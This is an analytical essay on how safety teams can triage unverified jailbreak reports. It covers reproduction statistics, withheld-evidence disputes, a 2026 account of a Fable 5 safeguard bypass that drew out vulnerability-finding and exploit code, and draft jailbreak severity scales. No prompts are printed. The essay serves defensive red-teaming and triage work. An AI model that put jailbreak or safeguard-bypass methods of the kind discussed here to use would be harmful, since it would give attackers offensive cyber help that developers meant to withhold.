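The missing factors did not prove that the method was useless, so specialists still had a reason to examine it. Turning a theoretical method into a fast program takes work, and an operation count can leave out something important. Cryptography FM's *Episode 14* features one of these specialists, Léo Ducas, and links to a test of the claim in the mathematics program SageMath. Aboumrad, Widdows and Kaushik (2023), of the quantum computing company IonQ, later reproduced factoring methods of this type and found that they do not scale to larger numbers. That work took expert time, whereas Schnorr could have settled the matter in his favour by publishing the two factors.

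A safety team can make a similar request of the invented reporter, who says that no safeguard survives the method. The team can choose several questions that its best-defended model refuses and whose answers the team already knows, then ask the reporter for the model's answers. If the claim is true, this should take minutes. A transcript of the model swearing would be weak evidence, like the factors of a 400-bit number, because people can get either one without a new technique.

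### When the team can't reproduce the effect

A failed reproduction is weaker evidence against a claim than it seems, because real vulnerabilities often fail to reproduce. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018) had experienced analysts try to reproduce 368 publicly reported memory errors in Linux software. Working from a single report, the analysts succeeded between 4.5% and 43.8% of the time, depending on which website the report came from. They succeeded 54.9% of the time with all the public information and some common sense, and 95.9% after extensive debugging and guesswork.

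The table shows how much a failure at each stage would lower the probability that a report is real, starting from 15%. It assumes that all 368 vulnerabilities are real and that unfounded reports never reproduce.

| What the analysts used | Vulnerabilities not reproduced | A 15% chance falls to |
|---|---|---|
| One report, least helpful website | 95.5% | 14% |
| One report, most helpful website | 56.2% | 9% |
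| All public information | 45.1% | 7% |
| The same, with manual debugging | 4.1% | 0.7% |

A quick attempt based on a thin report therefore proves almost nothing. Thorough attempts prove a lot, but they took the project 3,600 hours, or about ten hours per vulnerability, so a safety team has time for them only when a claim is serious.

The reports on more than 87% of the vulnerabilities lacked installation or configuration details, but the analysts could often guess these. They had much more difficulty when the reports did not explain how to trigger the flaw (26.4%) or included no proof-of-concept file (11.7%). For a jailbreak, the equivalent is the exact prompt, so a team should press for that before asking about other empty fields on the form.

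Ordinary bugs are also hard to reproduce. Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah (2014), in *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports*, found that developers had marked 17% of 188,319 bug reports as non-reproducible at some point. The researchers examined 1,643 of these and sorted them by cause:

| Why developers could not reproduce the bug | Share |
|---|---|
| Other fixes had probably removed it already | 45% |
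| The reporter's software, hardware or settings were different | 24% |
| The report lacked information | 14% |
| The reporter and developers disagreed about what the software should do | 12% |
| The bug appeared only some of the time | 3% |
| Other reasons, including mistakes by the reporter | 2% |

In most of these cases the reporter had probably seen something real. Only 3% of the non-reproducible reports were later marked as fixed, partly because other changes had already removed some of the bugs. With language models, intermittent effects probably account for far more than 3% of failures.

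Both studies mention a man who told Facebook he could post on any user's page. Facebook replied that his report "did not have enough technical information for us to take action on it". The company took the flaw seriously only after someone used it on its chief executive's page. A better reply would have named the missing information, such as the exact steps or the account he had used.

The number of attempts a team should make depends on the success rate the reporter claims. The table shows how many attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if that rate is correct.

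| Claimed success rate | Runs needed | Time at six minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 30 minutes |
| 25% | 11 | 66 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 30 hours |

For the lower rates, one success does not confirm the technique. If the plain request succeeds 5% of the time, 29 runs of it would produce one or two successes anyway.

If all the runs fail, the team can calculate whether more are worthwhile. Suppose a report that claims a 50% success rate starts with a 15% chance of being right. Five failures lower this to 0.7%. Another five runs take half an hour and would detect a technique with that success rate 97% of the time. If missing it would lose 400 hours, the extra runs are worthwhile when the chance is above about 0.13%, so the team should do them. If they also fail, the chance drops to 0.03% and the team can stop. A claim that started at 1% would already be down to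 0.04% after the first five failures, so the team could stop there.

Before a second round, the team should tell the reporter which version it tested, how many runs it made and what it counted as a success. The reporter may notice a difference that no employee would have thought of. Mu and colleagues' analysts found it useful to start with the details most likely to need an unusual configuration. A safety team could likewise start with any setting the reporter changed from the default.

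Asking reporters to do the repeated runs themselves would exclude some people with real findings. A hundred runs and a hundred comparison runs may exceed the limits of a free account, and repeatedly sending forbidden requests may get the account suspended. Closed programmes add other barriers, such as OpenAI's requirement that applicants to its biology programme already have a ChatGPT account.

The reporter should supply the prompt, the transcript and the circumstances, since only the reporter has them. The developer can repeat the test with little effort because it owns the model, can automate the runs and may have kept older versions. This shifts some work from a careless reporter to the team, but only after the reporter has sent an exact prompt. A script can make the first five runs before anyone reads the answers.

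## Claims whose evidence is withheld

Some reporters refuse to send the evidence a team needs to check their claims. The reporter in the invented example says the method is "too dangerous to put in writing". This could be true, because written instructions for bypassing a model's biology safeguards could do harm if they leaked, but someone with no method could say the same thing.

Nearly every careful researcher keeps the details of a flaw from the public until there is a fix, so that secrecy is no reason to doubt a claim. Refusing to tell the developer does count against a claim, because people with real findings have less reason to keep them from the company that has to fix the flaw. Suppose that 5% of reporters with a real finding refuse to tell the developer anything, and that 30% of reporters without one refuse. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.17 and lowers a 5% chance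 that a report is real to about 0.9%. These shares are invented, but it is hard to dispute that a refusal makes a claim less likely to be real.

Withholding a jailbreak from the developer is especially hard to justify for hosted models, because testing it means sending the prompt to the developer's servers. A reporter who claims to have confirmed the method on all major systems has probably already sent it to every major developer. Some business customers, however, have agreements that stop the developer from keeping their prompts. Reporters may also worry about who reads a general inbox or about losing their account, so the team can offer an encrypted channel and promise not to suspend the account.

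The reporter can often leave out the most dangerous part. If a prompt makes a model explain how to grow a pathogen, the reporter can send the prompt and black out the explanation, because the team can reproduce it by running the prompt.

### What settled four disputed claims

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which matches website names with numeric addresses, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). The flaw let an attacker send people who typed a correct name to a fake site. Kaminsky told the makers of DNS software in March, and they released patches together on 8 July. He withheld the details for another month to give people time to install the patches while "keeping the bad guys in the dark", as CircleID quotes him.

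Some experts suspected that Kaminsky had repackaged old work. A news report on the mailing list Information Security News quotes two researchers he had briefed. Paul Vixie, whose organisation made the most widely used DNS server software, said the problem was different from the one reported three years earlier. David Dagon argued that the world's DNS vendors would hardly have patched at the same time for no reason, an argument that people who had not been briefed could also assess. Kaminsky then explained the flaw to his most vocal critic, Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, who publicly retracted his criticism.

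The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess at the flaw, and someone at Matasano who already knew the details posted them. Matasano soon removed the post, but copies spread. Kaminsky (2008) said in *Black Ops 2008* that the first outsider to work out the flaw needed only about two days.

In March 2018 CTS Labs, a little-known company, announced 13 severe flaws in AMD's processors, one day after telling AMD. It published few technical details, and SecurityWeek reported that it had apparently tried to short AMD's stock, which would have earned it money if the price fell. Tom's Hardware called the situation a "catch-22 of credibility", because outsiders could not examine the evidence and the company had no track record to justify trusting it.

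But CTS Labs had also hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review its findings. CTS Labs told AnandTech, in *Our Interesting Call with CTS-Labs*, that it had given the firm all its code with instructions for running it. Trail of Bits confirmed in its *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) that the code worked on the hardware it tested, and left AMD to determine the full impact. AMD confirmed the flaws about a week after the announcement. In its reply, CTS Labs still disagreed with AMD about how hard the flaws would be to fix, and Trail of Bits' chief executive saw no immediate risk for most users, according to Dark Reading's *AMD Processor Flaws Real, But Limited*.

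The apparent bet against AMD was a good reason to discount CTS Labs' word, just as we would discount the word of Laplace's witness, who has bet on the number he reports. But the bet did not affect what the code did when someone else ran it. Tenable's *AMD Flaws Acknowledged* similarly argues that the announcement would have been difficult to take seriously without the outside review.

Unlike CTS Labs, Dragos Ruiu had an established reputation as an organiser of security conferences when, in 2013, he described malicious software that he called badBIOS. He said it survived a fresh installation of the operating system, spread between different kinds of computer, and kept communicating, apparently by sound, after he had removed the network hardware. He shared some files from the affected machines, but the people who examined them found nothing abnormal, and nobody has confirmed that badBIOS existed.

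Ruiu's defenders pointed out that each ability was technically possible. That year, two German researchers, Hanspach and Goetz, showed that laptops can exchange data through near-ultrasonic sound at about 20 bits per second. Their result made badBIOS less improbable, but it was not evidence that Ruiu's computers were infected. A triager who relied on reputation would have believed Ruiu and dismissed CTS Labs.

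On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted a paper with all his evidence for a quantum algorithm that would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum cryptography, encryption meant to resist quantum computers, relies on such problems being hard. Eight days later, Chen added a note that Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found an error in one step, and that he did not know how to fix it.

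| Claim | What the public could not see | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky, 2008 | How the attack worked | Private briefings, then a leak |
| badBIOS, 2013 | A sample that behaved as described | Nothing; no one confirmed it |
| CTS Labs, 2018 | Technical details and code | A paid review, then AMD's confirmation |
| Chen, 2024 | Nothing | Readers found an error in eight days |

In both cases where a claim with withheld evidence turned out to be true, the companies responsible for the fix had the details before the public announcement.

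### Proving a claim without revealing it

A reporter can use a hash to prove that they had a finding on a certain date. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly find another file that gives it, or work backwards from the string to the file. The reporter writes the finding in a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of the two together. After the fix, the reporter publishes the file and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. Without the random number, an outsider could hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match.

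A reporter who publishes a hash of a report can later prove that they had that exact text by that date, but not that the text is true. Until the reporter releases the text, nobody can tell from the hash whether it describes a universal jailbreak or something irrelevant. A reporter can also publish hashes of many different guesses and release only the one that turns out to be right. In 2026 Anthropic published hashes for software flaws it had found but not yet disclosed. As it releases the text behind each hash, outsiders can confirm that Anthropic already had the finding, but they can't use an unreleased text's hash to check whether the flaw is real.

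Before a test, a safety team can also send the reporter a hash of its private list of questions. Afterwards, it can reveal the list to prove that it did not change the questions after seeing the answers. If the questions are dangerous, it can reveal them to a third party instead.

In a private demonstration, the team chooses a target the reporter cannot prepare for. Suppose it sets up a test account on its best-defended model, picks five questions, each of which the model answers only 5% of the time, and reveals them when the session starts. If the technique does nothing and the attempts are independent, the chance that the model answers all five on the first try is about one in 3.2 million. A success would show that the reporter can now get past this model's safeguards, but not that they can get past those of other companies' models.

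The demonstration has to take place on the team's system, since a reporter could stage a video. The team's logs will then contain the technique, and the team should tell the reporter this beforehand. In other fields, a demonstration can keep the method secret. Schnorr, for example, could have published the factors of a large RSA number without explaining how he found them. A demonstration on a hosted model can rarely keep the method secret, but the developer needs the prompt anyway to fix the flaw.

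A reporter who distrusts the developer can give everything in confidence to an outside expert whom both sides accept. The expert tries to reproduce the effect, and the developer hears only the outcome. That outcome is better evidence if the expert ran code, as Trail of Bits did, than if the expert formed an opinion after hearing an explanation.

The strength of an expert's endorsement also depends on who the expert is. Suppose a friend of the reporter would endorse 95% of real findings and 40% of unfounded ones, while a hostile critic would endorse 60% and 1%. The likelihood ratio is 2.4 for the friend's endorsement and 60 for the critic's, so Ptacek's retraction was stronger evidence than praise from one of Kaminsky's supporters would have been.

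A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend says that two balls, which look identical to you, have different colours. You hide the balls behind your back, swap them or not, then show them again and ask your friend whether you swapped them. Your friend will always be right if the colours differ but can only guess if they don't, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, you are almost certain that the colours differ, but you haven't learned what they are.

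### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a claim about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet and most cryptocurrencies. Google had designed quantum circuits, sequences of operations for a quantum computer, that would make this encryption much easier to break. It published the size of the circuits but kept their design secret. In the paper, as quoted in Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto*, Google warns that adversaries could turn detailed blueprints into weapons.

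Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, calls the proof a compromise. He sees a 10% to 50% chance that a quantum computer able to break such encryption will exist within years. If one were built that soon, some companies would not have replaced their encryption in time, and publishing the circuits might help attackers more than defenders.

Google wrote a program that took a secret circuit as input, simulated it and counted its operations. The circuit added points on an elliptic curve, a calculation that the full attack repeats many times. The proof was meant to show that the program had run on some circuit and accepted it. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* gives the size Google claimed as 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits and more than two million Toffoli gates, a basic type of operation. The largest quantum computers had just under 100 logical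 qubits in July.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by zabuqasem, reports that the program tested the circuit on 9,024 sampled inputs. If the inputs were random, a circuit that was wrong for one input in 1,000 would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of passing, and a circuit that was wrong for one in 10,000 would have had a 41% chance. An attack might still work with errors that rare, but passing the test doesn't prove that the circuit is always right.

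The program also had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the firm used the bugs two weeks later to forge a proof of a circuit better than Google's on every measure. The forged proof was for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, and no such circuit can do this calculation. Until Google fixed the bugs, its verifier would have accepted a claim with no working circuit behind it. Trail of Bits says Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

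According to PostQuantum, an outside researcher named Schrottenloher also reconstructed the circuits Google had withheld. Gidney himself has criticised the secrecy for drawing more attention to the problem than open publication would have. Knowing that a solution exists can also remove the hardest part of finding it, and in Kaminsky's case an outsider needed only days. Announcing a dangerous technique while withholding the details may therefore give less protection than expected.

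Secrecy also made some people more suspicious. In *Two physics experiment questions*, Gutmann (2026) disagreed with a suggestion that Google was hiding something commercially valuable, and pointed to a paper he had co-written on how people have cheated in claiming quantum code-breaking records.

A zero-knowledge proof would be a poor choice for most jailbreak reports. The reporter would have to run the model inside the proof system, which takes enormous computing power and access to the model's weights. A program would also have to decide whether the model's answer was harmful, and a reporter could exploit that program's mistakes, much as Trail of Bits exploited Google's simulator. Even with a perfect proof, the developer would know that a flaw existed but not how to fix it.

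### The cryptography announcements of late 2026

At the end of 2026, two sets of AI discoveries about encryption became public within three days of each other. Outsiders could check one in detail but could barely check the other.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems underlying two American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check would catch an error like Chen's, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper.

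Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 outside experts. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared the same day as the papers. The algorithm's advantage grows with a quantity called the degree, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree fixed at 256 and become more secure by adding components. The panel calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even against the weakest versions of the standards, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The panel expects others to improve the attack and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography.

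Readers could check the panel's conclusion against the papers themselves. A day later, Ryan (2026) did so in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached much the same conclusion, and advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now. Ryan had also led the team that forged the proof about Google's circuits.

On 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not say which systems were affected, and at first it was unclear whether they meant the lattice results.

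Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the next day that the discovery was separate, new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The agency may have examined the mathematics itself, but outsiders can't tell, so its confirmation adds less than an independent check would.

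In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current encryption. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. If two rival companies really found the weaknesses independently, that is strong evidence that the weaknesses exist, but outsiders have only the companies' word that they did.

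| What an outsider might check | Lattice results | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems are affected | ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in theory | Not named |
| Whether the mathematics is right | Run the Lean proofs | Rely on the companies and agencies |
| How much an attack would take | Recalculate the panel's estimate | No figure published |
| Who has reviewed the work | A panel, in a public statement, and any reader | Government agencies, in private |

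People guessed at the missing details, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their theories. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

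These accounts are less independent than they look. The source and the briefing may trace back to the same few people. Valsorda's inference rests on the methods the NSA told operators to remove. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of those methods was approved for such networks, so the NSA had reason to list them whether or not anyone had broken them.

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But sceptics, too, could conclude little from this, because outsiders would see little evidence of even a serious discovery when the people who know the details are withholding them.

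The companies' actions are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Like the DNS vendors in 2008, they would be unlikely to take on so much work without good reason. The inference is weaker than in 2008 because organisations already had to replace this encryption eventually, and governments were urging them to hurry.

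For the same reason, acting on the warning without seeing the evidence can be sensible. An organisation that planned to replace its encryption by 2030 loses relatively little by starting the most important systems now, so even a modest chance that the warning is right may justify starting early. Soghoian warns that a rushed replacement could be costly and could take important systems down, so the argument doesn't justify replacing everything at once. A safety team that receives an unsupported warning can likewise take steps that require little effort and are useful anyway, such as keeping its logs for longer or rerunning its own tests.

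The uncertainty also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how severe the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

The companies could let outsiders check more without publishing an attack. The joint statement contains no hash of the findings, though a hash would at least have let the companies prove later what they knew on 5 December. If the attack is practical, a panel could generate a new public key and ask the companies for the matching private key, which would prove the claim without revealing the method. That test would not work if the attack is faster than cryptographers had thought possible but still far too slow to use. A zero-knowledge proof might work, but the companies would have to say which encryption the attack targets.

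Soghoian's simpler proposal is to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak publicly. As he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. In 2008, Vixie and Dagon could tell the public that Kaminsky's flaw was new and urgent without explaining how it worked.

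## Judging how serious a reproduced finding is

Suppose the invented reporter sends the text, and Model A gives a usable answer in 62 of 100 runs with it and 3 of 100 without it. The technique works, but the team still has to find out how serious it is. An attacker who could get the same answers from a search engine, a free security tool or a weaker model gains nothing by getting past Model A's safeguards.

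The team needs to estimate the capability gain, which is how much more the attack lets an attacker do than existing tools and weaker models already allow. To do this, the team runs the same requests on the best alternatives available to an attacker and has a specialist judge every answer without knowing which system wrote it. If a weaker public model gives equally good answers without a jailbreak, the attack exposes a gap in the team's safeguards but creates hardly any new danger.

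In June 2026 a disagreement about capability gain took one of the most capable public models offline for almost three weeks.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

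Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the next few days, mostly from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

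The written order, an export control directive, arrived at 5:21 pm. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day with an extra classifier.

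### What weaker models could do

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and reported that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, and the eight it named include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

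This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced, because a reporter usually shows a few examples and may well show the easiest. Suppose a jailbroken model can find 40 flaws in some software, and a weaker model can find 30 of them. If a report lists four of the 40, chosen at random, there is a 30% chance that the weaker model can find all four. The comparison would then show no capability gain, even though the weaker model cannot find a quarter of the flaws.

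The flaws in this case were also a poor test of the technique's limits. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes them as minor and previously known, so they might have appeared in a model's training data. A better test would use the technique on tasks that the weaker models have already failed. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it did not describe a test of this kind.

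A team that runs the comparison should also give each model the same help and the same number of attempts. If an employee points the weaker model to the faulty lines of code, while the jailbroken model had to search the whole program, the weaker model will look better than it is. Giving the weaker model more attempts would have the same effect.

### The case for each side

Officials had some reason to take the warning seriously. The administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the company's troubles. A warning that goes against the sender's interest is more believable, but Amazon builds AI models too, so its interests were mixed.

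The calls from other companies are harder to interpret. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If the other companies were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls added little new evidence.

Amazon's credibility was mainly a reason to believe that the bypass worked, which Anthropic later confirmed. That credibility was much weaker evidence about capability gain, which anyone with the report could measure by trying other models.

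The officials also criticized Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access. An administration official added that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell short of Mythos. Gaps in safeguards do matter more in a more capable model, so this was a fair reason to test the technique quickly on harder tasks, but it did not show that the technique would succeed at them.

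Anthropic called the finding narrow and said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some jailbreak. CNAS agrees that all models are vulnerable in principle. Anthropic had a commercial interest in both claims, since it lost revenue each day offline. Its test results deserve more weight than its description of the finding because it named the models it tested, so Amazon or the government could repeat the tests.

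Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what ordinary defenders would ask, and that AI models need to help with such work. Her opinion is better evidence than the opinions of people who had not seen the report, but Anthropic chose her, and she judged the report without running her own tests.

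On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this finding was minor. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't prove it, because by then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. That doesn't prove it either, because safeguards can be strong as a whole even if one finding is serious.

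By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a bypass. CAISI could have repeated that comparison before the government issued an order with no end date. If officials feared an attack in the meantime, a pause of a day or two would have allowed enough time for the comparison. Anthropic could have offered such a pause, and the government's source claims that offering one would have prevented the order.

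Overrating the finding also affected users after the model returned, because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The fix therefore does little to hinder attackers, and programmers more often get answers from a weaker model than the one they chose.

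### Anthropic's draft scale

After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, starting from a distinction between three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets the model to comply with a request that the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of them.

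The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A team scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | Question | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
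| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

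If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is informational, however broad, easy or well known it is. On Anthropic's test results, Amazon's finding would be informational. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's other examples. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is critical, while a harmless database attack taken from common tutorials is informational.

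The scale separates two kinds of expertise that are easy to confuse. Capability gain depends on knowledge of cybersecurity, and ease of weaponization depends on skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week could still give a novice hacker abilities that no other tool offers. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs cybersecurity expertise to check it. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only two are real, a novice would struggle to tell which two.

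Because the levels grow exponentially, adding scores is roughly like multiplying the quantities they represent. This makes sense because a technique that works on ten times as many targets and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times as much harm. But very different findings can have the same total. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis, though the first might reveal a catastrophic flaw to one skilled person and the second might give many people a mild advantage.

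In such cases, Anthropic lets a team raise the initial severity level but never lower it. A team might raise it if one output is dangerous by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

This rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay a serious finding after scoring it. But the developer can still choose low scores to begin with, and a single zero for capability gain ends the process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that outside testers already find that developers listen to them but dispute severity. Whoever scores capability gain should therefore publish the comparison behind the score, or at least show it to the reporter.

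The discoverability axis creates a different problem for triage, because a technique scores 0 while a trusted reporter keeps it secret and the maximum once it is online. If a team postpones a fix because the score is low, the reporter may lose patience and publish, which raises the score before a fix is ready. The team should calculate a second score that assumes publication and use it to set the deadline for the fix.

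### When the baseline moves

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. Two of its examples imagine a jailbroken model finding the flaw at that time. The company assumes that no other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak scores high for capability gain. Another example imagines a jailbroken model finding the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated informational.

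A severity score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. If a developer rates a jailbreak as high and takes four months to fix it, new public models may have reduced its severity to low by then. Severity can also rise when the developer releases a more capable model. The same technique that produced only tutorial-level answers from the old model may produce expert-level ones from the new model. Teams should keep the jailbreaks they rated as informational and rerun them before each release.

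The choice of baseline can also lead several developers to ignore the same danger. Suppose two companies' models refuse the same dangerous request, but each can be jailbroken. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can decide that their own jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, and neither has a reason to fix it. Attackers can use whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, which is why *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, compares what it would cost to jailbreak each of four leading models.

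One remedy is to count only what attackers can get without a jailbreak. Anthropic found that other public models discovered the flaws without one, so its comparison meets that standard. But the remedy excludes too much if another model's safeguards take only a minute to bypass, because attackers can in practice use that model. A team could then report two figures, with and without jailbreaks, and tell the other developer about its weak safeguards.

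### How CNAS would rate a jailbreak

CNAS published its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It wrote them for the US government. They cover every kind of dangerous request, whereas Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity.

Two of the CNAS axes closely match Anthropic's. "Universality" measures whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the content is, and capabilities that are already available rank lowest. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, so it combines most of Anthropic's "discoverability" with part of its "ease of weaponization".

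The fourth, "depth", has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak lasts for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. A technique that unlocks one answer before the safeguards recover may be enough to obtain a dangerous fact, but it won't sustain a break-in that takes hundreds of steps. Anthropic touches on this under breadth, noting that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

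A low rating is provisional because depth can change quickly. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days.

CNAS gives no formula for combining its axes and no rule that stops the rating when a jailbreak adds no capability. Officials could still rate such a jailbreak as universal, deep and widespread, and they would have to decide for themselves how much the lack of capability gain mattered. Anthropic's stopping rule is clearer, and it would have settled the Fable 5 dispute if both sides had accepted the test results. The CNAS proposal is stronger on who should do the testing. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, then try it on models from across the industry, so a developer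 would no longer be the only party measuring the capability gain from a flaw in its own model.

The ratings are useful only if they lead to different responses. CNAS lists responses that get stronger as the risk rises: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. In June the government went straight to an order that ended public access. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It has said less about the intermediate levels, which a triage team would use most often.

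### Revisions since July

Anthropic still labelled its scale an "early draft" in late November 2026. Work on a shared standard has moved at least partly to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a rating system that considers a jailbreak's capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes.

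*The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A standard that Amazon and Anthropic both accept could prevent another dispute like the one in June, but every member would be rating flaws in its own products.

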